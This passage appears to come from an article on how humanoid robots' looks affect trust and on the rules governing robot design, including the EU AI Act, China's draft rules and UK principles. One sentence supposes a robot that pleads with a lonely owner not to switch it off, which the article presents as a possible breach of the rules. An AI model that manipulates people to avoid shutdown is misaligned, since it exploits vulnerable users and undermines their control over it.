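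Avoiding gender cues seems the best default for most robots. Apparent gender has had weak and inconsistent effects on liking and trust, so makers lose little by leaving it out. Sparrow and colleagues also point out that representing a woman as a machine designed to serve could encourage people to treat women as objects, or could be wrong in itself.

XPeng plans to let customers choose their robot's body, but the company is still responsible for how its robots look, because it decides which bodies to offer and which one to show on stage.

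### Faces and eyes

Companies that give their robots faces usually say they want people to accept the robots. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the Texan company Apptronik, told Jones that people who fear robots are "not going to embrace" them. Apptronik's Apollo has two cameras for eyes and a screen where its mouth would be. The Chinese company Fourier gave its care robot expressive eyes and padded upholstery. It also made the robot four inches shorter than its other models, because people in its tests felt intimidated by robots taller than 5 feet 6 inches, the height of NEO.

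Fourier's reasons are plausible for a robot that helps a frail person out of a chair. People in the German survey of care and factory robots also preferred a human-like design for care. But being willing to have a robot nearby is different from trusting it to do its work, and a friendly face is not evidence that the robot can lift someone safely.

Hoffman thinks eyes are inappropriate, and he calls faceless robots like Tesla's the most "honest" design. He says a robot should be approachable "like an elevator is approachable". People step into elevators because elevators have a long safety record and someone inspects them. A smiling face on the doors would not improve the safety record or the inspections.

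A face can also distract a supervisor, as decorative eyes on an industrial arm did. Arrows can show a robot's next move almost as well as eyes can.

Boston Dynamics has tried to keep the benefit of a face without giving its Atlas robot one. Atlas has no eyes, and its head is a cylinder with a flat front inside a ring of light. The head turns like a camera lens to show where the robot is looking and what it is about to do. Atlas can also turn its torso all the way round and walk off "backwards". Alberto Rodriguez, who directs work on the robot's behaviour, told Jones that the company wanted "to remind people Atlas is a robot". The design seems sensible for a factory, but workers who expect Atlas to move like a person may be surprised when it reverses direction without turning its feet. The company would need to observe people working beside the robot to find out whether this happens.

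### Testing a design by behaviour

Most makers could learn more from what people do with a robot than from how they rate it. Suppose a company wants to know whether to give its home robot eyes. It builds two versions with the same body and software, one with eyes and one without, and randomly assigns one to each household. It tells the households that the test will include some mistakes. The robot then makes suggestions, a few of them wrong but harmless, such as putting a pan in the wrong cupboard, and the company records how often people follow the right suggestions and how often they follow the wrong ones.

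Deciding whether to give a robot eyes requires knowing how often people follow both its right and its wrong suggestions. For example, people might follow 95% of the right suggestions and 70% of the wrong ones from a robot with eyes, compared with 90% and 50% from one without. If the robot is right 98% of the time, 1,000 suggestions include 980 right ones and 20 wrong ones. People would follow 49 more right suggestions from the robot with eyes (931 against 882) and 4 more wrong ones (14 against 10). The eyes are worth having only if following a wrong suggestion does less than about 12 times as much harm as ignoring a right one. That may be true for suggestions about pans, but it is unlikely to be true for suggestions about medicines. A questionnaire would probably have favoured the eyes in both cases.

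Such a test has to be large. For a decision with two possible outcomes, a common rule of thumb for the number of people per version is:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average rate at which people follow the robot, and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 16 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level.

In the first drone experiment, people reversed 58% of their identifications when the robot disagreed. To detect a 5-point difference around that rate, a study would need about 1,560 people for each version of the robot (16 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 0.05²), if each person makes one decision. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many people.

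| Difference to detect | People per version |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 97 |
| 10 percentage points | 390 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,560 |
| 2.5 percentage points | 6,240 |

An experiment with 20 people per version can reliably detect only differences of about 44 percentage points or more. Many experiments on robots' looks were not much larger, so those that found no effect on behaviour could easily have missed one that mattered. Even a five-point rise in how often people follow bad suggestions would mean 500 more mistakes a day if 10,000 households each got one bad suggestion daily.

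Researchers can recruit fewer participants by having each person make several decisions, but a trusting person tends to be trusting every time. If the correlation between one person's decisions were 0.2, six decisions would provide only as much information as three from different people, and each version would still need about 520 participants, whereas the second drone experiment had about 140.

Few university laboratories can recruit thousands of people to work with a physical robot. A company with hundreds of robots in shops or warehouses could record thousands of decisions during ordinary work. It would have to test each version of the robot at many sites to avoid mistaking differences between workplaces for effects of the robot's appearance. Workers who want a say in whether robots are introduced, as the Hyundai union did, would have good reason to ask for the results.

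### What the rules cover

None of the rules described here specifies what colour or gender a robot may have, but several concern whether a robot can pass for a person or whether people rely on it too much.

The European Union's AI Act, which applies only in part until 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), includes both kinds of rule. Under Article 50, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and a recent amendment did not postpone it (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). It matters most for androids and for voices on the telephone. Nobody is likely to mistake Digit for a person, so its maker has little to disclose. A visitor must be able to tell that a robot's replies come from an AI, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her that a human operator is steering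 the robot.

Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, and can override or stop the system. These requirements don't yet apply. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the amendment moved the date for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists machinery as a special case, so makers of factory robots can't assume that the 2028 date applies to them.

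Even when it applies, Article 14 will not require a maker to measure whether a robot's face or body makes people rely on it more. Making people aware that a robot can be wrong may not be enough, since participants in the drone experiments still deferred to the robot even though it warned them about its mistakes.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes closer to regulating the design of a robot's body. Where relevant, makers of machines that learn and act with some autonomy must enable them to respond to people appropriately, for example through gestures or facial expressions. The machines must also communicate what they are about to do in a way that operators can understand. They could do this with a face, but also with a ring of light or an arrow.

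In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and step in when they show signs of dependence. A companion robot could fall under such rules because of how it talks, even if it didn't look human, while a silent humanoid in a warehouse would not.

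British guidance is more direct about appearance but isn't binding. In 2010, a group of experts convened by two UK research councils drew up five principles of robotics. Under one of them, designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". NEO's knit suit easily meets this principle, since nobody would mistake it for skin. A robot that pleads with a lonely owner not to switch it off might violate it, even with a plain metal body. BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, treats anthropomorphism as a possible source of harm. It advises makers to avoid it where it is unnecessary and to use it only for limited, well-defined purposes, so a maker should have a specific reason for giving a robot eyes.

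Safety standards for robots deal mainly with physical injury. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and a newer project, ISO 25785-1, concerns industrial robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. Cutting the power usually makes a bolted-down arm safer, but it may make a two-legged humanoid fall on the person who did it. Someone who has only worked with arms might not expect that from a robot that looks as steady as a person.
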